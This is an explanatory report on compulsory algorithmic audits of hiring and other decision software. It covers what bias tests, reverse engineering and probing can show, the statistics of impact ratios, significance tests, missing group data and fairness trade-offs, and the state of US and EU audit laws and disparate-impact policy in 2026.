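# Compulsory algorithmic audits: what bias tests, reverse engineering and probing can establish, and where they fail

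## What is a compulsory algorithmic audit, and who must undergo one?

A compulsory algorithmic audit is an examination of a company's decision-making software that a law, a regulator or a court settlement requires. For example, an employer in New York City might get four thousand applications for thirty posts and buy software that reads each CV and ranks the applicants. Recruiters then interview from the top of the list and never open most of the files. Under the city's Local Law 144, the employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and remains responsible for meeting these requirements even if another firm wrote the software. Applicants have no part in the test.

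The conclusions an auditor can justify depend on the test method and on how much of the system the company lets the auditor see.

### Audits, assessments and inspections

People in this field use "audit" loosely. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, applies the term to any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reviewing a company's internal policies to inspecting its data and models. Under that definition, a company's memo about its own product and an outsider's test are both audits, so it helps to distinguish four narrower terms.

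An impact audit examines how an existing system affects people. Someone outside the team that built the system judges it against stated criteria. The criteria are the part most often missing. The British regulators found few specific rules or standards for auditors to follow outside closely regulated sectors such as health and aviation. They concluded that an audit without agreed standards amounts to advice and cannot give assurance.

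An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation describes the likely effects of its own system, usually before the system is used. It relies on design papers, plans and forecasts. In an assessment of the ranking software, the organisation might note that the vendor trained it on the CVs of past hires, nearly all of them men, and propose a remedy. The organisation could not count the women the software rejected until the software was in use.

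A bias audit is an impact audit limited to differences in outcome between groups. *Working it out*, a project page from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studied the New York law, describes the approach as targeted and non-comprehensive. For example, software that ranked applicants by lottery would do well in a bias audit because no group would fare much worse than another, even though the software would be useless to the employer.

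A regulatory inspection is broader. A regulator or professional auditor examines whether a system complies with the law, and may use documents, interviews, data and code. Inspections often follow a suspicion of harm. The Australian competition regulator, for instance, inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates, which customers could not easily check from the list of hotels alone.

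The term "third party" is also used inconsistently. The Ada Lovelace Institute reserves it for researchers, journalists and others who work independently, and calls an auditor under contract to a customer a "second party". By that definition the New York auditor is a second party, because the employer is the customer. American legislators call much the same arrangement a third-party audit. In a statute, the term therefore usually means that the auditor is a separate firm with no stake in the result, although the company may have helped choose the auditor or paid for the audit.

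### Three ways to test a system

In a bias test, the auditor sorts past decisions about real people by group and compares the selection rates, the share of each group that received the favourable decision. If the ranking software shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. From these rates the auditor can establish that a difference exists, but not why. Calculating them requires the company's records and some way to know each applicant's sex.

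Auditors use reverse engineering to infer the rule behind a system's decisions. They send the system many inputs, record the outputs and fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the hidden one. Suppose a short formula reproduces nearly all the software's scores and deducts points for a career break. That deduction may explain the women's lower selection rate, but a different rule could produce the same scores on the same CVs.

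In probing, the auditor designs inputs to answer a particular question. In a paired test, the auditor submits two CVs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the first name, and compares the scores. If the software always gives the same CV the same score, any difference within the pair must come from that signal. Auditors can also probe a system with artificial users. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* created 100 automated accounts that watched videos on TikTok, to find out what the recommendation algorithm would infer about each account and then show it.

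The methods overlap in practice. Reverse engineering and probing both consist of sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. Probing tests whether one change in the input affects the output. Reverse engineering generally takes many more inputs because it is meant to recover the whole rule.

### What the auditor may see

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs, called queries, to a model and see only its outputs. An auditor with black-box access to the ranking software can upload a CV and read its score, but can investigate why the score is 71 only by uploading more CVs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal parameters and computations to trace how the software arrived at 71. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as letting the auditor read design documents or work with the training data without inspecting the model itself. A bias test on past decisions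 fits neither category well, because it requires no access to the model, only records that the company may be alone in holding.

A compulsory audit involves the company that built or uses the system, an auditor who tests it, and a regulator that enforces the duty and may or may not read the full result. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, audits are meant to narrow a gap in knowledge: the developers of a system know more about it than the organisation that uses it, which in turn knows more than its customers or regulator. But the auditor also starts out knowing less than the company. The forum heard that auditors, especially academics and non-profit organisations, often lacked access to systems because companies were reluctant to cooperate or because auditors who collected data from websites risked legal sanctions. A legal duty means the company can't refuse an audit altogether,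 but it doesn't automatically give the auditor the model, the data or the code.

Software is only one step in most decisions. A recruiter may overrule the ranking or follow it blindly, so an auditor who tests only the ranking software doesn't learn whom the recruiters hired. The British regulators say they are concerned with the whole process by which an organisation reaches a decision, including human review.

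### Who is under a duty in December 2026

The laws apply to quite different companies, and several of the best known require no outside testing. A settlement can also bind a single company. Meta, for example, accepted an outside reviewer in 2022 when it settled a US Justice Department suit over housing advertisements. The table covers only general laws.

| Law | Who carries the duty | What the law requires | Applies from |
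|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, with public results | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yearly independent audit of compliance with the Act | In force since 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and users of software that influences important decisions | Notices, records and human review; no audit or impact assessment | 1 January 2027 |
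| EU AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and users of systems for hiring, credit and similar purposes | Risk management, checks of data for bias, documentation; mostly self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced AI models | Yearly independent audit of compliance with safety rules | 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration with the state | 1 January 2029 |

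New York City's law is the oldest and narrowest of these. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls it the first legally mandated regime of algorithmic bias auditing. It covers decisions about jobs, and the auditor compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, applies to much bigger companies. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act. One obligation is to assess each year the risks its service creates, including risks to the right to non-discrimination. The audit therefore covers discrimination only indirectly. The auditor must judge whether the company assessed and reduced the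 risk as the Act requires, and may do so without measuring outcomes for any group.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies hiring software as high-risk. Providers, the firms that put a system on the market, must manage its risks, examine its training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a hiring tool normally certifies its own compliance, and an outside body takes part mainly in the case of some biometric systems. Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders that score credit applicants, must also write an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. In the terms set out above, the Act produces impact assessments and leaves room for regulatory inspections, but it does not require an independent audit of every company with a ranking tool.

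Those duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would originally have begun.

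### Colorado repeals its duty before it starts

Colorado came close to imposing a broad duty to assess AI systems for discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act covered companies that used AI for consequential decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and other necessities. The Act required them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run a risk-management programme and conduct impact assessments. These duties were due to start on 30 June 2026.

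Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state's attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the original law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions.

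The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mainly requires notices. From 1 January 2027 a company must tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe the technology's role. The person may then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the case, though the company must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies must also keep records for at least three years.

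EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, writes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, including impact assessments, along with the duty of care and the duty to report to the attorney general. The law firm Goodwin is less concerned in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and user according to fault, and it voids contracts that would shift it from one to the other. Goodwin expects that this may push both to test their systems anyway, and adds that other statutes, such as the state's privacy act, may still require an assessment.

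Goodwin may well be right about firms with good lawyers. But a company that tests its software for its own legal defence can choose the criteria and keep the results private, and an affected applicant gains little from a test that nobody outside the company reads. However, the 2024 law that Colorado repealed required companies to write about their own systems and never ordered an independent audit.

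### Illinois requires audits, but for catastrophic risk

Two months later, Illinois went in the other direction with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Large frontier developers are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced systems.

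The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

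Redaction is the weak point because the developer decides what to black out to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe its reasons only as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

The yearly auditor under SB 315 reports whether a developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirement to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and with related requirements. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack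 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model that marked down every woman's CV in Illinois would fall outside this definition. Other laws forbid such discrimination, but SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to look for it.

With the Act, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits in an AI law, but New York City had required independent audits of hiring software years before. DLA Piper's description of the Act as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement leaves out the city's law. The New York auditor measures how software affected groups of applicants, which is an impact audit, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety procedures, which is a compliance audit.

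### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires any company to undergo an audit. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls them the state's "new audit requirements", a phrase that is easy to misread.

AB 1405 regulates the people who sell audits. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work for the company, or seek a job there during the audit. Each report must also state the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This disclosure could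 help readers distinguish a system that passed a thorough examination from one that the auditor barely examined.

The term "covered audit" covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that measured selection rates without examining the company's controls would arguably not qualify.

SB 813, the companion law, gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require AI developers or operators to hire such an organisation or undergo a covered audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Companies have one reason to take part, because a court hearing a lawsuit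 over harm from an AI system may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

Other legislators are still at the planning stage. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on several of these bills, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that Virginia has directed a state commission to recommend legislation on licensing AI auditors. In Congress, members of both parties have circulated a draft that would make large frontier developers hire federally licensed auditors.

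The American audit laws of 2026 deal far more with compliance procedures and catastrophic risk than with discrimination. That year, the only state with a broad requirement to assess AI systems for discrimination repealed that requirement. Among the American laws in the table, only New York City's requires an outsider to measure how software treats different groups of people.

### Pledges are not duties

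Calls for outside audits also come from the AI industry. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, covers industry proposals alongside state and federal legislation. A company that has only volunteered for an audit can drop the plan without breaking any audit law, but a developer that violates the Illinois Act risks a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

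## What can a bias test on past decisions show?

Comparing selection rates takes only simple arithmetic. The harder parts of a bias test are deciding which decisions to count, finding out which group each person belongs to, and interpreting any difference in the rates.

Suppose an employer's ranking software assessed 1,000 men and 800 women last year and shortlisted 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The men's selection rate is 30% and the women's is 25%. The demographic parity gap is five percentage points, and the women's impact ratio is 25/30, or 0.83.

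### Choosing the decisions and the groups

Those 1,800 decisions come from the employer's files, and someone has to choose the period, the jobs and the stage of hiring. New York's Local Law 144 leaves much of this open. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a firm that sells such audits, point out that a company could use data from anywhere and any period. They suspect from the population figures in some published audits that the applicants were not New Yorkers. The law also lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues observe in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

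Auditors mostly assign people to groups using what applicants chose to disclose on a form. New York's law borrows its categories from the EEO-1 report, in which large American employers have told the federal government the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers every year since 1966. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, voted on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring the report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Employers that asked about race mainly to fill in the federal form now have less reason to ask.

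If the software gives scores and leaves the shortlist to recruiters, the auditor must also decide what counts as being selected. Under New York's rules, the auditor of a scoring tool counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large difference at the top of the ranking. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same midpoint, but the standard deviation of the men's scores is 20% larger. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least two of the women's standard deviations above the midpoint, it will interview 4.8% of the men and 2.3% of the women, which is an impact ratio of 0.48.

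### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

An impact ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule as written in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is looser than its reputation. Federal agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

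A significance test measures how surprising the gap would be if the software had no tendency to favour either sex. Overall, the software shortlisted 500 of 1,800 people, or 27.8%. If that were the underlying rate for both sexes, the gap between two groups of this size would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the chance variation) of about 2.1 percentage points. The two-proportion test divides the observed gap by that figure:

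z = (0.30 − 0.25) / √(0.278 × 0.722 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)) ≈ 2.35

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.9% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. American courts have long used a similar threshold. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would be suspect.

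"Chance" here refers to who happened to apply that year, and the test treats those applicants as a sample from a larger flow. The software itself may be entirely deterministic.

The same table therefore passes the four-fifths rule and fails the significance test. The two results are compatible because the rule concerns the size of the gap in the records, while the test concerns whether an underlying gap of zero could plausibly explain them. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.97 for the underlying impact ratio. The interval excludes 1, which is why the difference is significant. It also includes values below 0.8, so an auditor who reports that the software "passed" is describing last year's applicants and can't promise the same result for next year's.

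The number of records can reverse either result. With a tenth as many records in the example, 30 of 100 men and 20 of 80 women are selected. The ratio is still 0.83, but z falls to 0.74, which is far from significant. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 29.5%, z is about 2.4 although the ratio is 0.98. An employer that picks five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it counts every possible way of sharing eight places among twenty people, shows that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 65% of the time.

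The result under the four-fifths rule also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass an initial screen, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the screen rejects women at five times the rate of men.

Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, call the four-fifths rule a crude measure that will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny. They accept that Fisher's test and similar tests fix some of its faults, but argue that all tests that only compare rates of favourable outcomes share important limits. One of these limits appears if the same 1,800 applicants applied for two different jobs.

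| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Office | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Both | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

Women did as well as men in the warehouse and better in the office. They did worse overall because most of them applied for the job that was harder to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it can also make overall figures look fair when there is a real disadvantage. Splitting the figures by job is not always right, however. If the employer showed its warehouse advertisements mostly to men, the split would hide what hurt the women. The auditor needs to know how people came to apply, which the table of decisions doesn't show.

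### Applicants of unknown sex

If the software also shortlisted or rejected 400 applicants who never gave their sex, an auditor would usually leave them out and still report 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits they studied lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Leaving these people out is harmless if their reasons for not answering are unrelated to their sex and their chances of being shortlisted. But applicants who expect discrimination may well be more likely to leave the question blank.

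An auditor can calculate how far the 400 could change the result without assuming anything about them. Let *n* be the number of known women, *a* the number of those women who were selected, and *x* the number of people of unknown sex. If *m* of the *x* people are women and the software selected *s* of those women, the women's true selection rate is (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *m*).

The rate is lowest if the software selected none of the hidden women, so that *s* is zero, and if there are as many of them as possible, so that *m* equals *x*. It is highest if everyone of unknown sex is a woman whom the software selected. This gives the bounds that Gerchick and colleagues use:

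*a*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 16.7% (200/1,200) to 50% (600/1,200). If the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's lies between 0.56 and 1.67. At the top of that range, women are the most selected group, so under New York's definition the auditor should divide by their rate, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.6. The records are therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for either women or men.

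Holding the men's rate fixed is a simplification, because applicants of unknown sex who aren't women are presumably men. If 160 of them were women who were rejected and the other 240 were men who were selected, the women's rate would be 20.8%, the men's 43.5% and the ratio 0.48, which is below the supposed minimum.

The records usually also show how many of the 400 the software selected, but this narrows the range very little. If it selected 110 of them, about the same share as everyone else, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.46. The range shrinks more if the auditor assumes something about who the missing people are. Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that the applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the rest. About 178 of the 400 would then be women, and with the men's rate fixed, the ratio would lie between 0.68 and 1.29. An auditor can defend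 that assumption as more realistic than the worst case, but the audit data can't confirm it.

### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

When data is missing, many auditors guess. They can guess a person's sex from how often parents gave that first name to girls and to boys. For race in the United States, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published in 2009. It combines census data on the racial make-up of people who share a surname with census data on where people of each race live.

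The method starts with the applicant's surname. Suppose half the people with that surname are Black and half are white. The auditor then finds that 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each percentage by 0.5 gives odds of four to one that the applicant is Black, or a probability of 80%. In general, the probability of a race given surname and place is proportional to the probability of the race given the surname, times the probability of living in that place given the race.

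This method works only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. They are often related, because families and immigrant communities cluster. Marriage changes surnames, and the census list leaves out rare ones. Many Black and white Americans share the same surnames, so estimates of their race depend mostly on address, which is a weak indicator in a mixed neighbourhood.

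Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an auditor guesses the sex of the original 1,800 applicants from their first names and gets one in ten wrong, among shortlisted and rejected applicants alike. The group labelled men then contains 900 men and 80 women, of whom the software shortlisted 290 (29.6%). The group labelled women contains 720 women and 100 men, of whom it shortlisted 210 (25.6%). The impact ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.87, and z drops from 2.35 to 1.88, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

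Errors can also exaggerate a gap when they are correlated with the outcome. BISG easily identifies a Black applicant in a mostly Black neighbourhood. If a lender's model marks down that neighbourhood, the applicants the auditor confidently labels Black have the worst results, while Black applicants who live elsewhere and did better drop out of the group. Jiahao Chen and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) by guessing race from location alone on mortgage applications where race was known. They found that assigning people to a group when their estimated probability passed a cut-off, such as 80%, generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. Counting each person fractionally, as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, tended to understate it.

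Regulators have relied on such guesses in large cases. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, and the Justice Department used BISG to argue that the car lender Ally Financial charged minority borrowers more. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it outside mortgages. The company paid $98 million to settle, and the car-lending industry disputed the method for the next few years. An auditor who uses BISG should at least report the result under several cut-offs and test the guesses on people whose race is known.

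### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Even with perfect records, an auditor would still have to choose which rates to compare. The best-known dispute over this choice began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues. It investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years.

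ProPublica compared Black and white defendants with the same outcome and found that COMPAS's errors tended to disadvantage Black defendants and favour white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants and about 23% of the white ones as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

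Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the reporters had picked the wrong comparison. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so the company compared people with the same rating. By that measure, COMPAS looked much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, about 63% of Black defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended, against 59% of white defendants with those ratings.

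Both sides had their sums right. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived the reason from the definitions of the error rates. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Northpointe relied on this measure.
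- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rated high risk. ProPublica's main complaint was about this measure.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives:

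FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 others, a rate of 17%. No reprogramming can close that gap while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups, because the formula determines the false positive rate from those two measures and the base rate. In Broward County, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones faced new charges, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

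Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated, so that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score, *h*, in both groups, and non-reoffenders should have the same average score, *l*, in both groups. Calibrated scores average out to a group's base rate, *p*, so *ph* + (1 − *p*)*l* = *p*, which rearranges to *l*/(1 − *h*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *h* and *l* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the score predicts perfectly, with *h* equal to 1 and *l* equal to 0.

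Software that makes no errors can still fail a test of equal selection rates. Suppose 50% of the men who apply for a job and 30% of the women could do it well, and the software selects exactly those applicants. The impact ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The theorems don't establish which measure is right, and they take the base rate as given. In Broward County the base rate was the rate of new charges, which depends on where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If the police catch one group's offences more often, that group's measured base rate is too high, and a score calibrated to it has the same error. The problem is worse in hiring, because nobody finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the impact ratio doesn't require this information, and they understand why New York chose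 it. But they warn that equal ratios don't show that the software judged anyone's qualifications properly. For example, an employer could equalise the ratio by shortlisting well-qualified men and picking women at random.

### What a disparity proves in law

Under American law, unequal selection rates can start a discrimination case without deciding it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this ban covers practices that look neutral but work against one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and intentional discrimination disparate treatment. The power company in that case required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither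 had much to do with success in the jobs.

Congress wrote the procedure into the statute in 1991. The person who complains must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even an employer that demonstrates this can still lose if the other side shows that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

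A bias test helps mostly with the opening stage, and only partly even there. The 25% and 30% figures in the running example do not show whether the ranking software or the mix of jobs caused the difference. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case based on the racial make-up of different jobs in an Alaskan salmon cannery because the workers had not tied the imbalance to a specific hiring practice.

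The impact ratio has no bearing on business necessity, which depends on the job. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, for example by showing that people with high scores later perform better at work. The employer in the example would need to compare the software's rankings with a measure of later performance, such as sales figures or supervisors' ratings, but it would have this data only for the people it hired.

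A less discriminatory alternative is easier to look for in software than in interviews, which an employer can't easily rerun. A developer can retrain a model many times, with different inputs or settings, and compare the versions on the same records. Suppose the ranking software deducts points for career breaks, and a version without the deduction predicts supervisors' ratings just as well. If the new version shortlists 224 of the 800 women and still 300 of the men, the women's rate rises to 28% and the impact ratio to 0.93. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that several equally accurate models almost always exist for the same task, and that companies covered by civil rights law should therefore have a duty to look for the least discriminatory one. But the statute puts the burden of proof on the person who complains, who normally can't retrain the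 employer's model or even see it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases in 2025 and 2026. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the EEOC had named AI in recruitment as a priority, but the order makes it hard for the agency to act against a tool that discriminates unintentionally, which is how most people expect software to discriminate.

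The most detailed legal argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department sent to the EEOC on 9 June. The opinion accepts that disparate-impact claims exist but reads them as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Its concern is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will quietly hire by quota. As evidence, it cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

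On this reading, all three stages change in the employer's favour. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job. The person who complains must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost and other burdens into account. If there is reasonable disagreement about the alternative's cost or effectiveness, the employer wins on that point.

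For the ranking software, the employer would probably need little more than a plausible account of why career breaks matter. The applicant would need evidence that the version without the deduction is just as good, which requires access to the model. The opinion also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, but treats refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact as a sign of bad intent. A company that tests ten versions of its software and picks the one with the best impact ratio by race could reasonably wonder whether it is adopting such an alternative or intentionally discriminating.

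According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has for years applied the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact side by side. They have a good point about precedent, but today's Supreme Court may not follow it. The opinion emphasizes a 2026 decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the court narrowed a similar rule for voting rights.

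The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive portions of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December. New York's auditors would still have to calculate impact ratios after a rescission, because the city's own rules define them.

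Other agencies have made similar changes:

- **Credit.** The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that on 22 April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, after some 64,500 comments that were mostly opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Two civil rights and community groups sued over it in October, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.
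- **Housing.** In January the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed to delete its rules on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reasons: such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race.

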